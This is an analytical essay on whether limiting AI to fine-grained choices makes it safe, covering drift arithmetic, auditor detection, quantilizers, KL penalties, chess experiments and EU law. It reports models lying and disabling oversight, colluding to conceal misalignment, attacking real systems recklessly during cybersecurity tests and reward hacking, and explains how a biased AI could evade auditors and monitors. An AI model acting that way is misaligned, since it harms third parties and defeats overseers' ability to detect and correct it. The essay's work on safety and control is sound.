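# Limits on the safety gained by giving AI authority only over fine-grained choices

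## What the claim says and who makes it

Companies increasingly use AI systems as agents, which are programs that receive a goal and carry it out on a computer with little supervision. One proposal for keeping such systems safe, here called "restricted authority", is for people to make the large decisions, such as what the goal is, which plan to follow and what kinds of action are acceptable, while the AI decides only the details. Each detail matters little, so an AI that gets details wrong should do little harm. Much of the proposal's appeal is that most organisations already treat junior staff in a similar way.

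Suppose an editor at a research institute commissions a report on whether a city should build a tram line, and the city council will read it before voting. The editor decides the question and the outline (costs, passengers, disruption, alternatives), and an AI writes the sentences. The question and the outline are coarse choices, which people keep for themselves. Under restricted authority, the AI may make only fine-grained choices, which are decisions about how to carry out a coarse one. For example, it chooses whether to write that the line "will cost 900 million" or "could cost as much as 900 million", whether the bus alternative gets a page or a paragraph, and which of two passenger forecasts comes first.

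Suppose the editor has a neutral draft and lets the AI polish it overnight. The AI may change one sentence at a time, and no change may alter a figure or reverse a sentence's claim. This rule is a step limit, a bound on how much any single choice may change. By morning the AI has made three hundred changes. "Some residents object" now reads "a few residents object", and costs that were "likely to rise" now "may rise". No edit broke the rule, yet the draft has become a case for the tram. This is drift, which happens when many choices, each within the step limit, move an outcome in one direction.

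A total limit restricts how much all the choices together may change, or what state they may lead to. For instance, the editor could show the finished text to a few outsiders and reject it if they can tell which option it favours.

### Three versions of the claim

"Restricted authority makes AI safe" can mean at least three things:

- Weak version: the restriction limits the harm that any single AI decision can do.
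- Middle version: it limits the harm that all the AI's decisions can do together.
- Strong version: it makes even an AI with bad aims safe.

The weak version is close to true by definition, because any choice that could do great harm on its own was misclassified if it was called fine-grained. No single sentence is likely to ruin the tram report, for example, though a misplaced decimal point in the cost might come close.

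The middle version does not follow from the weak one. Limiting the effect of each edit does not limit the combined effect of three hundred edits unless something also caps their number or keeps them from all slanting the same way. Honest errors often slant different ways. A careless AI will make the tram sound better in one sentence and the bus in the next, so much of the slant cancels out. Under the strong version, nobody can count on that, because an AI that favours the tram will pick the wording that helps the tram every time it has a choice.

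### The case for leaving AI the details

The most developed argument that people can safely keep the coarse choices comes from two computer scientists, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. Their *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) responds to the fear that an AI with long-term goals of its own would outmanoeuvre humanity. They argue that such an AI would face people aided by plenty of "short-term" AI. In their usage, a short-term goal yields a product that someone can judge on its own merits, such as a piece of software or a bridge design. A long-term goal calls for a strategy whose worth shows only after years of following it. People would therefore lose control only if, in several key domains, the only powerful AIs were those with long-term goals.

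Barak and Edelman doubted this because better forecasting methods lose their advantage over long horizons. A sophisticated weather model far outperforms a crude one a few days ahead, but eventually neither does better than a rule of thumb. They expected the same of companies and countries, where many hard-to-predict agents interact over years, so that past some horizon extra intelligence would not improve predictions. They concluded that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive, and that AI's strength would lie in low-level decisions it makes once someone has set the strategy. They allowed that AI might also advise on strategy, provided it could explain its advice in terms of a measure people understand, such as market share. But they thought boards would refuse a plan with no short justification, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be explained only by an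 enormous tree of moves and replies.

Their data are weaker than their argument. They reasoned that if strategy rewarded raw information processing, leaders would come from the top tenth of a percent, about three standard deviations above the mean. But on Swedish army entrance tests, heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and mayors about 0.6, compared with about 1.2 for doctors. The leaders' scores reflect whom boards and voters pick, so they are poor evidence about what a mind far outside the human range could do with a company.

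A further argument was that if a system is rewarded only at the end of a long series of actions, and each action may lead to a dead end, the useful training signal shrinks exponentially with the length of the series. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, about 37% of attempts get through a hundred steps and roughly one in 23,000 gets through a thousand.

If all of this is right, it shows that people give up little by keeping strategy to themselves. To argue that this is also safe, Barak and Edelman relied on a separate premise, that short-term systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals". In a footnote they conceded that training in short episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals, but judged that avoiding this would be easier than aligning an AI meant to care about the distant future. Their case therefore assumes that the AI has no bad long-term aims, whereas the strong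 version of the claim needs a defence against such aims. Short-term work can also have large effects. A bridge design is short-term by their definition, and a bad one can kill people. Barak and Edelman acknowledged that short-term AI could carry many risks.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025), in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, argued from how people manage workers instead of from forecasts. People routinely delegate work to others whose interests differ from their own, and they have techniques for doing it. One is least privilege, under which a new employee gets a key to one office and a login for only the files the job requires. Lee thought this would work better on AI than on people, because a company can create a fresh copy of an agent for each task and put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that holds only what the task needs. Another technique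 is review. Software firms track every change so that they can undo it, run automatic tests, have an experienced developer read the code, and may release the change to one percent of users first.

For larger decisions, Lee described a cycle in which someone writes a proposal, others criticise it, and only then does anyone act. This was his answer to Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors, who warned in 2024 that competition might force organisations to cut back on costly human checks. An AI may one day draw up a factory in five minutes, but building it will still take months, so a week of review adds little to the total time. Reviewers can also supply missing information as well as intelligence. For example, a chief executive who sees the blueprint may realise that she left a design goal out of her instructions.

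When Lee tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it asked his permission before running potentially harmful commands. He often did not understand what a command was for, grew tired of approving them, and began to give blanket permission. He was reassured that the agent could reach only the files in one directory. He had replaced a check on each step with a limit on where all the steps together could lead. Combined with review of the finished work, that limit makes a respectable case for the middle version, but the case depends very little on the individual choices being small.

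In a February 2025 blog post, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, described the division of labour as AI being the engine and humans the steering wheel. His main interest is how large groups govern themselves. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he wrote in a later post that the core weakness of democratic systems is people's limited attention. He thought AI could help with that, but he called the idea that "AI becomes the government" dystopian and "doom-maximizing once AI becomes strong".

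Buterin seems to have in mind that a driver steers for the whole journey. MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration* reported that in August 2025 he complained that developers were trying to make AI as "agentic" as possible. He said more openings for human input would improve the results and be "better for safety", and he preferred models that people can correct as they go. By that standard, an editor who hands over an outline on Monday and collects the report on Friday has hardly steered. The safety he describes comes from frequent correction, which limiting an AI to fine-grained choices does not by itself provide.

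Buterin has held to this view since. In February 2026, a developer described an agent built to earn money, improve itself and copy itself. According to ForkLog, Buterin responded that as AI grows powerful enough to be dangerous, work of this kind raises the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome". That May, he again discussed human agency and the risks of relying too much on AI in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), a conversation with two interviewers.

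### If the AI has bad aims

Lee comes closest to asserting the strong version. He wrote that it does not matter "(very much)" whether AI agents can scheme, that is, pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. He was responding to a study that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in December 2024. The researchers gave models one goal in their standing instructions and a conflicting goal in the user's request, and some models lied about what they were doing or tried to disable oversight. Lee accepted the finding but argued that every organisation already has people with ulterior motives, and that variants of the mechanisms that contain them should contain AI agents too.

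A reader objected in a comment on the article that a sandbox contains only an AI that cannot hack its way out. Human approval likewise protects only against an AI that cannot persuade people to approve, for instance by producing good plans very reliably. Lee had said that he does not really believe in superintelligence, but this does not fully answer the objection, because a system can be good enough at hacking to escape a sandbox while being unremarkable at much else.

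Barak has moved further, though he has announced no retraction. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he still held a position close to restricted authority, saying that AIs should follow the rules and that people should write them and decide when to update or break them. By March 2026, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, he thought that AI had arguably passed the level at which reliable human supervision could deliver safety. He saw it as good news that models could now monitor other models.

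That July Barak, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), pointed to an OpenAI model that had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. The summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, and he called it a model that can "conceive and execute long-term plans". He and Edelman had argued earlier that such a system would not have much of an edge, not that it was impossible. The refutation also counts as a short-term product under their old definition, since a mathematician can check it on its own merits. But the example makes it harder to hope that useful AI will be unable to plan far ahead.

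Barak's confidence now rests on what he calls "bounded misalignment". By this he means that current models may cheat at a task, or ignore common sense to finish it, but by and large do not pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated goal. If so, a copy that monitors will not collude with a copy that acts, and adding more monitors raises the chance of catching a failure. In the LessWrong discussion of *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he said this argument would fail if models were observed to have the same persistent long-term goals as workers and as monitors, in which case a hundred monitors would be no more useful than one.

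One reader there cited incidents in which a model had tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. Barak replied that their detection was a good sign, and that he was denying only widespread collusion. Another reader made a point that seems more damaging, that an AI told to maximise profit might take power from its owners to do so. The bad aim can therefore be the coarse choice itself, pursued in a way the owners never intended.

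### Four questions that decide the matter

Any version of the claim stronger than the weak one depends first on whether anyone can draw the line between coarse and fine choices. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, observe that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal. The agent's actions can depart from the goal, resulting in altered data, deleted files or misallocated resources. Similarly, if a person writes "alternatives" in an outline, the AI still decides what the alternatives are.

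Small effects may also add up to large ones. Work on low-stakes alignment, which deals with settings where no small number of decisions matters much, depends on people correcting the AI before the harm accumulates. Passi and Singh worry that a small mistake can cascade because agents act fast and across many systems at once.

Correcting errors in time requires a monitor that can detect what matters. Simplex is an engineering design that lets an unproven controller run only while a proven one could still take over. It works with measurable quantities such as an aircraft's speed and altitude, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the slant of a report.

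The remaining question is whether people will keep making the coarse choices. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher who has modelled the erosion of human agency with the mathematician Alvin Moon, warns in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that there may be no clear moment when people lose control. Decisions might seem to get easier until AI has shaped every option that people see. At that point, he says, they are no longer in charge. The editor may reach this stage without discomfort, by asking the AI for three outlines on a busy morning and picking the best.

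## Where the line between coarse and fine choices falls

A choice can be fine-grained in two senses. It can be a low-level step in a plan that someone has already settled, or it can have small consequences. An organisation can fairly easily limit an AI to choices that are fine-grained in the first sense, by writing down the goal and the plan and leaving the rest to the AI. But this protects people only if those choices also have small consequences.

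A choice's level in the plan and its importance usually go together, so people seldom separate them. In the tram report, they diverge once the AI does more than polish. Under the editor's heading "passengers", the AI has to pick a main forecast. Suppose there are two respectable ones, 20,000 trips a day and 45,000. The choice is a detail in the plan, below the question, the outline and the heading, but it may decide the matter for the council if fares cover the running costs under only one of them. Meanwhile the editor may spend an afternoon deciding whether disruption should come before alternatives, a coarse choice that hardly matters.

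The consequences of a plan's choices are harder to list in advance than its levels, because they depend on facts that may emerge only during the work. People are therefore tempted to draw the line by level and assume that lower-level choices have smaller consequences.

### Spread and choice by lot

The spread of a coarse choice is the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes the AI can reach while staying within that choice. If an outline leaves room for both an excellent report and a badly misleading one, its spread is large, no matter how many headings it has.

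Some spread in how well the options turn out is unavoidable if the AI is to be useful. To be useful, the AI must do better than a lottery that picks at random among the ways of carrying out the coarse choice. If it does better by some amount g, at least one option must beat the lottery's average by g or more. At least one other option must then fall below that average, so an AI with room to help also has some room to do worse than chance.

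How much worse depends on how the values are distributed. Among n equally likely options, the total shortfall below the average equals the total gain above it, so if one option lies g above the average, the worst must lie at least g/(n−1) below it. With two options, the possible loss is as large as the possible gain. The worst of a thousand options may be only g/999 below the average, though it could be far lower.

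Letting an AI choose which combination to try on a lock adds little risk. If one combination in a thousand opens the lock, an AI that finds it is very useful, while an AI that deliberately enters a wrong one does barely worse than choosing at random. The risk is greater when an AI chooses among a thousand wordings of a medicine label, of which 999 are equally good and one gives ten times the correct dose. Choosing at random would produce the dangerous label once in a thousand times, so a careful AI is only slightly better, but an AI that wants to hurt someone would produce it every time.

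This suggests testing whether people would be content to make the choice at random. If any option would do, the stakes are low and the AI adds nothing by choosing. If some options would do harm, the AI may be useful, and someone has to ask how bad the worst option would be. The average result of a random choice is a fair guide to what a careless AI would do. But an AI with bad aims could pick the worst option, so it shouldn't be trusted to choose the medicine label, even though a random choice there does well on average.

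Cases like the lock favour restricted authority only if people recognise a bad outcome before it does harm. A defender of restricted authority could reply that most useful work is more like the lock. Programming partly is, since most wrong programs simply fail to run and the programmer tries again. But when a program does its job and also leaks passwords, nobody sees it fail.

Spread also depends on how skilled the chooser is. Given the tram outline, a skilled writer can produce both a better honest report and a more persuasive dishonest one than a clumsy writer can. If Barak and Edelman were right that AI's strength lies in low-level decisions, the spread within the same coarse choice grows as AI improves.

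### Hand-and-brain chess

In one variant of chess, two partners play on the same side and split every move into a coarse choice and a fine one. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides which knight to move and where.

The brain leaves much of the choice to the hand. A player in the middle of a game has about 30 legal moves. If all are equally likely, picking one takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Chess has six types of piece, so naming one supplies at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The hand supplies at least the other 2.3 bits, as much as in a free choice among five moves. The hand's share is larger at the start of the game, when White has 20 legal moves, 16 with pawns and four with knights, so the brain supplies at most one bit out of 4.3.

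The number of bits in a choice depends on how many options there are, not on what is at stake. After the brain says "queen", the hand may be able to deliver checkmate or give the queen away, while in another position all the rook moves may be about equally good. A cautious brain therefore cares less about how many moves it leaves the hand than about how bad the worst one is.

Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, recruited 21 members of a chess club, from novices rated 400 to strong club players rated 2200. Each played with Maia, an engine that imitates human play, set to an intermediate rating of 1500. On each turn, the player chose whether to be the hand or the brain. Over 1,167 moves, players chose the hand 609 times and the brain 558 times.

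In interviews, many players said that naming the piece gave them more control. One chose the brain's role to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in", after the AI had lost a knight through an early move. Another switched almost entirely to the brain's role in the middle of the game and named pieces with which the AI could not lose much. Both judged the coarse options by the worst the AI could do with them. Their reports of feeling in control are weaker evidence than a measurement of control, but their method for getting it was sound.

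Before the game, the players also said which role they would prefer with different partners. Thirteen of the 21 wanted to be the brain if the partner was weaker or about equal, and 14 wanted to be the hand if the partner was stronger. Those 14 would have left the coarse choice to the better player, but restricting AI to fine-grained choices requires people to keep the coarse ones even as the AI improves.

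The players also had trouble telling mistakes from sabotage. One became convinced that Maia was playing worse on purpose, and another thought it could find good moves but sometimes chose not to. In fact, Maia was only imitating a middling human player. If an AI were sometimes losing on purpose, its moves might look similar.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which the stronger engine was always the brain, and so made the coarse choice. The experiment tested which brains work well with a weak partner. The hand was a version of Maia trained on the games of players at roughly the 20th percentile of skill. One candidate brain looked ahead using only Maia's predictions and evaluations. In ordinary chess it scored less than 1% against Leela, a superhuman engine, but when it played as the brain, its team took about 60% of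 the points against teams with Leela as the brain. With this hand, at least, predicting the partner's moves helped a brain more than playing better chess did.

Another of their engines made that knowledge explicit. For each type of piece, it estimated how likely the hand was to make each possible move, averaged the chances of winning over those moves, and named the type with the highest average. This works for a hand whose habits the brain can model. Against a capable hand that wants to lose, the brain should instead name the type whose worst move does the least damage. But this rule excludes the queen whenever the hand could throw her away, so the brain will pass over many winning moves that an honest hand would have found.

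Neither experiment shows how well the brain's authority protects against a strong hand with bad aims. Hamade and colleagues made the hand weak by design. In the newer study, Maia was rated 1,100 points above the weakest player, but it was not playing to lose. A direct test would put a superhuman engine in the hand's role, instruct it to lose, and measure how good the brain must be to win anyway. Running thousands of such games would take little compute.

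Even that test would favour restricted authority in one way, because the rules of chess fix the hand's options completely. A hand told to move a knight cannot move a bishop or interfere with another game.

### When a detail reaches outside the task

Anthropic tests the hacking skills of its Claude models with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of information from a machine in a fictional scenario. The task is the coarse choice, and it is narrow. The model makes the finer choice of where to look.

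In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that models attempting these exercises had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Another published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. That September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, bringing the total to seven test runs.

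None of the models abandoned the coarse choice. Anthropic found that each kept trying to solve the exercise it had been given, with no sign of a further goal. Which machine to search is about as low-level as a decision in the plan can be, and in a sealed test the worst it can lead to is a failed exercise. Once the connection was open, the same decision could harm strangers. The people who set up the tests understood the task but misjudged how much the outcomes could vary, because they wrongly believed the test was sealed.

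A careful AI might have noticed that the detail had become a large decision, and stopped. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed. By September it had changed its view and described "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

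Researchers gathered part of the evidence by restarting the models at points in the original runs and changing what they saw. Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise, became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the package, generally carried on until the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Yet when researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the run, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model could interpret the evidence, but did so less well while it had a task to finish. This is a problem for any arrangement in which the AI itself decides when a detail has become important enough to refer to a person.

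Anthropic later ran one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor had similar trouble. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

Such incidents were very rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But when it built a simulation to provoke the behaviour, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. Anthropic warned against reading much into the exact figures, because an automated tester was trying to elicit misconduct and some models correctly thought they were in a simulation. Still, the gap suggests that the incidents were rare in good part because models seldom faced an impossible task, unclear limits and an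 open connection at once.

Anthropic believes that isolating the tests properly would have prevented the incidents. It also thinks that a prompt explaining which systems were in and out of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. Isolation reduces the spread of possible outcomes by putting the worst ones out of the AI's reach. Naming the permitted systems moves the line between coarse and fine choices, because people, rather than the AI, then decide where it may look.

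### How European law draws the line

Legislators have had to decide which supporting tasks are too minor to regulate. The European Union's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, including those for certain uses in eight areas such as hiring, public benefits and border control. Article 6 of the Act makes an exception for a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, its provider must intend it to do at least one of four things:

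- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of an activity that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment

The exception never covers profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate people, for example to predict their reliability or performance at work. Providers judge whether the exception applies to their own systems, but they must document the assessment and register the system.

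The general test concerns consequences, while the four conditions mostly concern a task's place in the process. The European Commission tries to reconcile the two in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It states that there is no separate assessment of risk beyond the four conditions, so a task's place in the process is used as a proxy for its consequences. But it also wants officials and companies to read the conditions narrowly and in light of whether the system materially influences the decision.

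In its examples, a system that handles visa files may scan documents, sort them into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it labels documents as "useful" or "less useful", or ranks them in a way that evaluates them. Looking up the relevant law for an official also counts as preparatory work, but recommending an outcome in a particular case does not. By this reasoning, choosing which passenger forecast a reader sees first could be more than procedural.

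The condition about improving finished work is the closest match to the editor's overnight polish. The Act's example is an AI that improves a text someone has already drafted. The tram report is outside the eight areas, but an official's draft decision on a benefit claim would be covered. The Commission says an improvement must not produce a materially different result. Applying that standard means comparing the finished text with the original, which could catch a slant that checking each edit would miss.

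A company also cannot escape the rules by dividing a high-risk job among several systems that would each be exempt, because the Commission would assess the combination as a whole, including agents that work through linked actions. Requiring human involvement does not by itself earn the exemption. It counts only as evidence that the AI's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work.

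All this is provisional, because the guidelines are still a draft. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May. A summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), reports that businesses had until 23 July to comment and warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

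The duties themselves do not apply yet either. They were due to start in August 2026 for the eight areas, but lawmakers postponed them that year. They now start on 2 December 2027, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

The Court has already ruled on a similar line in data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and passes the scores to lenders. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that scoring someone is not making a decision, because any harm comes from the lender's independent choice.

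The Court disagreed. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), it held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Ruth Boardman pointed out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the legal obligation therefore falls on the agency as well as the lender. The Court left a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provides a valid exception.

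The SCHUFA ruling does not interpret the AI Act, but the two laws lead to similar results for credit scores, because scoring a person's creditworthiness is a form of profiling. Classification under Article 6 depends on what the provider intends the system to do, and the provider settles it before the system goes on sale, whereas the ruling makes a score's status as a decision depend on how someone else uses it. If one bank treats a score as a minor factor and another rejects everyone below a cut-off, the same calculation counts as a decision only at the second bank.

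The tram report has the same difficulty. The AI's choice of which forecast to put first is a detail if the councillors study both, but it may decide their vote if they read only the first page. The editor writing the outline cannot know which they will do.

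## How small choices add up

The choice of which passenger forecast comes first is unusual because it could decide the council's vote on its own. Most of the AI's overnight edits could not, so the combined effect of three hundred of them on a reader depends mainly on whether they favor the same side.

### The arithmetic of drift

Let e be the most that one choice can move the outcome under the step limit. For simplicity, suppose every choice moves it by exactly e, either towards the tram or away from it. If all n choices favour the tram, the outcome moves by n times e.

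If each choice is equally likely to go either way, most of the movement cancels out. From a distance x, the next choice leads to x + e or x − e, and the average of the squares of those distances is x² + e². Each choice therefore adds e² to the average squared distance, which comes to ne² after n choices, so the typical distance is e√n. Three hundred careless edits would typically slant the report by about 17e, while three hundred edits in the same direction would slant it by 300e.

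Suppose each choice moves the outcome by e, and a change of 1,000e is harmful. A thousand choices in the same direction would cause that change. If the directions are random, a thousand choices typically move the outcome only about 32e, and it takes about a million to typically move it 1,000e.

An AI can do harm by favouring the tram only slightly more often than the bus. If it favours the tram in 55 choices out of 100 and the bus in 45, the outcome moves by an average of 0.1e per choice, or 1,000e over 10,000 choices. Over the first 100 choices, this lean is hard to distinguish from chance, because each moves the outcome by about 10e. But the effect of the lean grows in proportion to the number of choices, n, while the effect of chance grows only in proportion to √n, so after 10,000 choices chance accounts for only about 100e in either direction.

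Tightening the step limit helps much more against a careless AI than against one that consistently leans in one direction. If people halve the limit, the careless AI needs four times as many choices to do the same harm, but the leaning AI needs only twice as many. An AI that works ten times as fast as its predecessor more than offsets that doubling. The step limit has to come with some limit on repetition, which the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX lacked.

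Real choices differ in size, and their effects may not simply add up. A councillor who notices three slanted sentences may distrust the rest, or a slanted first page may affect how they read everything after it. The sums show roughly how fast drift grows, but nobody could use them to predict a vote.

### What an auditor can catch

A defender of restricted authority can use the same numbers to argue that a lean is detectable. Suppose an auditor marks each edit as favouring the tram or the bus. Among 780 edits, a balanced AI would make about 390 of each kind, and a split of 418 to 362 or more lopsided would occur by chance only about 5% of the time. An AI with a 55 to 45 lean towards the tram would make about 429 edits in its favour, and would have an 80% chance of reaching 418. If the auditor treats 418 as an alarm, they will probably detect the lean by the time the outcome has moved about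 78e, less than a tenth of the way to harm. By 2,000 edits, the chance of missing it is below 1%.

An auditor who repeats the test after every edit needs a stricter threshold, since each test is another chance of a false alarm. Even so, for a lean of this size the auditor wins comfortably. Slighter leans are harder:

| Lean | Choices needed to reach 1,000e, on average | Choices needed for an 80% chance of detection | Drift by then |
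|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 5,000 | 190 | 39e |
| 55 to 45 | 10,000 | 780 | 78e |
| 51 to 49 | 50,000 | 19,600 | 390e |
| 50.4 to 49.6 | 125,000 | 123,000 | 980e |
| 50.1 to 49.9 | 500,000 | 1,960,000 | 3,900e |

Halving the lean doubles the number of choices needed to do harm but quadruples the number the auditor needs to see to detect it. If the lean is weaker than about 50.4 to 49.6, the harm usually comes before the auditor can detect the lean. No single report contains 125,000 choices, but an AI that words answers for millions of people could make that many in a short time.

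The table also assumes that the auditor always marks the direction correctly. An auditor who is right only 60% of the time, and errs equally in both directions, will see a 55 to 45 lean as 51 to 49. Detecting that takes 19,600 choices, but the AI does the harm in 10,000. To detect the lean before then, the auditor has to be right about 64% of the time, and an auditor who can only guess will never detect it.

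Counting how many choices favor each side is also not enough if the choices differ in size. The AI could make half its edits favor the tram by as much as the step limit allows, and the other half favor the bus by almost nothing. The count would be even, but the report would move toward the tram by an average of about e/2 per edit, or about 1,000e after 2,000 edits.

An AI with bad aims would therefore bias only the choices that nobody could score. An auditor can easily tell which side benefits when "some residents" becomes "a few residents". Comparing the city with Nantes instead of Sheffield is much harder to score, unless the auditor knows how both tram systems turned out and which other cities the AI considered. Drift is most dangerous in choices like the second, which favor one side even though nobody can tell which.

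### Choosing at random from what a trusted person might do

People can also limit drift by limiting how far the AI's choices depart from those of someone they trust, which doesn't require anyone to judge directions. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, presented a design of this kind called a quantilizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the design starts from a distribution of actions, such as all those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The AI ranks the actions by how good it expects them to be, then picks at random from the best fraction, q, which is the top 10% if q is 0.1.

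This limits harm because discarding the other 90% makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely as it was. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted distribution alone. In the medicine label example, if a trusted writer would give the dangerous dose once in a thousand times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most once in a hundred, even if the AI ranked the dangerous label first. The guarantee holds whatever the AI's goals are, as long as the AI cannot interfere with the draw.

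*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also points out that somebody has to supply the trusted distribution and decide how much risk to accept. Accepting more risk will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

Carey (2019) showed in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that the guarantee also depends on the kind of mistake in the AI's ranking. The guarantee is useful if the ranking overrates bad actions, as when an AI gives a high score to a trick that its designers would hate. If the ranking can instead underrate good actions without limit, simply imitating the trusted person gives a better guarantee.

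Quantilizers had mixed results when Carey tested them on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. In each task, the score given to the AI differed from what the designers wanted. In all three, an AI that simply maximised the score exploited it and did badly by the designers' standard, and the quantilizers did better. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only when they imitated the top 1% of demonstrations. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

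Carey ranked complete attempts at a task, so the fraction q applied once to a whole series of actions. Under restricted authority it would be more natural to apply q to each fine-grained choice, but the guarantee then weakens very quickly. For example, a trusted writer who is equally likely to word each of twenty sentences in favour of the tram or the bus will favour the tram in all twenty about once in a million reports. If the AI picks each sentence from the better half of the writer's wordings, and counts those that favour the tram as better, all twenty will favour the tram every time, even though the rule makes no single wording more than twice as likely.

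When the rule applies separately at n steps, the limit on expected cost rises from 1/q to (1/q)ⁿ times the trusted cost. For q = 0.5 and n = 20, the multiplier is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. For 300 edits at the same q, it has 91 digits, which makes the limit useless in practice. MIRI acknowledged that Taylor's analysis had found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games.

The factor of a million is a worst case that arises only when the harm depends on how the choices combine. If each sentence might libel someone, and the damage from each libel does not depend on the other sentences, then doubling the chance of a libel in every sentence only doubles the expected damage. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses a similar assumption to extend quantilizers to long series of decisions, and gives an efficient method for computing what such an AI should do. The assumption does not hold for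 the slant of a report, because a sentence that favours the tram does little harm if the next one favours the bus.

Taylor illustrated the danger with a deliberately far-fetched example in which an AI buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The AI could cause a disaster by choosing trades that spell out the code of a hostile AI. Yet a coin toss would have produced any single trade half the time, so no test applied to one trade at a time could rule out such a disaster.

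People could instead apply the rule once to the whole series. To keep the overall factor at 2 over twenty sentences, the AI could discard only the worst 3.4% of wordings at each sentence, since 0.966 to the power 20 is about 0.5. Over three hundred edits, it could discard only about the worst 0.2% at each one. An AI under that limit would write almost exactly as the trusted writer does, so keeping the guarantee would mean losing most of the improvement people wanted from the AI.

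### A total limit spent early

But the AI does not have to spread its departures evenly. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied a related method, in which developers who train a language model by reward penalise it for straying from a "base" model that imitates human text. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is roughly how much evidence a reader would get, on average, that the text came from the new model and not from the base. It is measured here in nats. Ten nats are enough for the new model to always do something that the base model would do about once in 22,000 times. Twenty sentences that all favour the tram would take more, about 14 nats.

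In one experiment, an AI played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available language model, played the student and also served as the base model. Another program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and that score was the teacher's reward. When the teacher was allowed to diverge from the base model by up to 20 nats over the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated each empty reply as neutral, which earned the teacher half marks every time.

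The teacher used much of its allowance on the first few silences. Once the transcript showed two people not talking, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the allowance. The early choices had changed what counted as a small departure. Something similar can happen to the tram report if the editor compares each draft only with the one before. After a hundred edits in favor of the tram, another one is consistent with the previous draft.

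Cohen and colleagues then lengthened the conversation without raising the total divergence allowed. This lowered the average allowed per token (a word or part of a word), yet the teacher's silences were about as common as before with 10 nats and more common with 20. The researchers advised developers to think about the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

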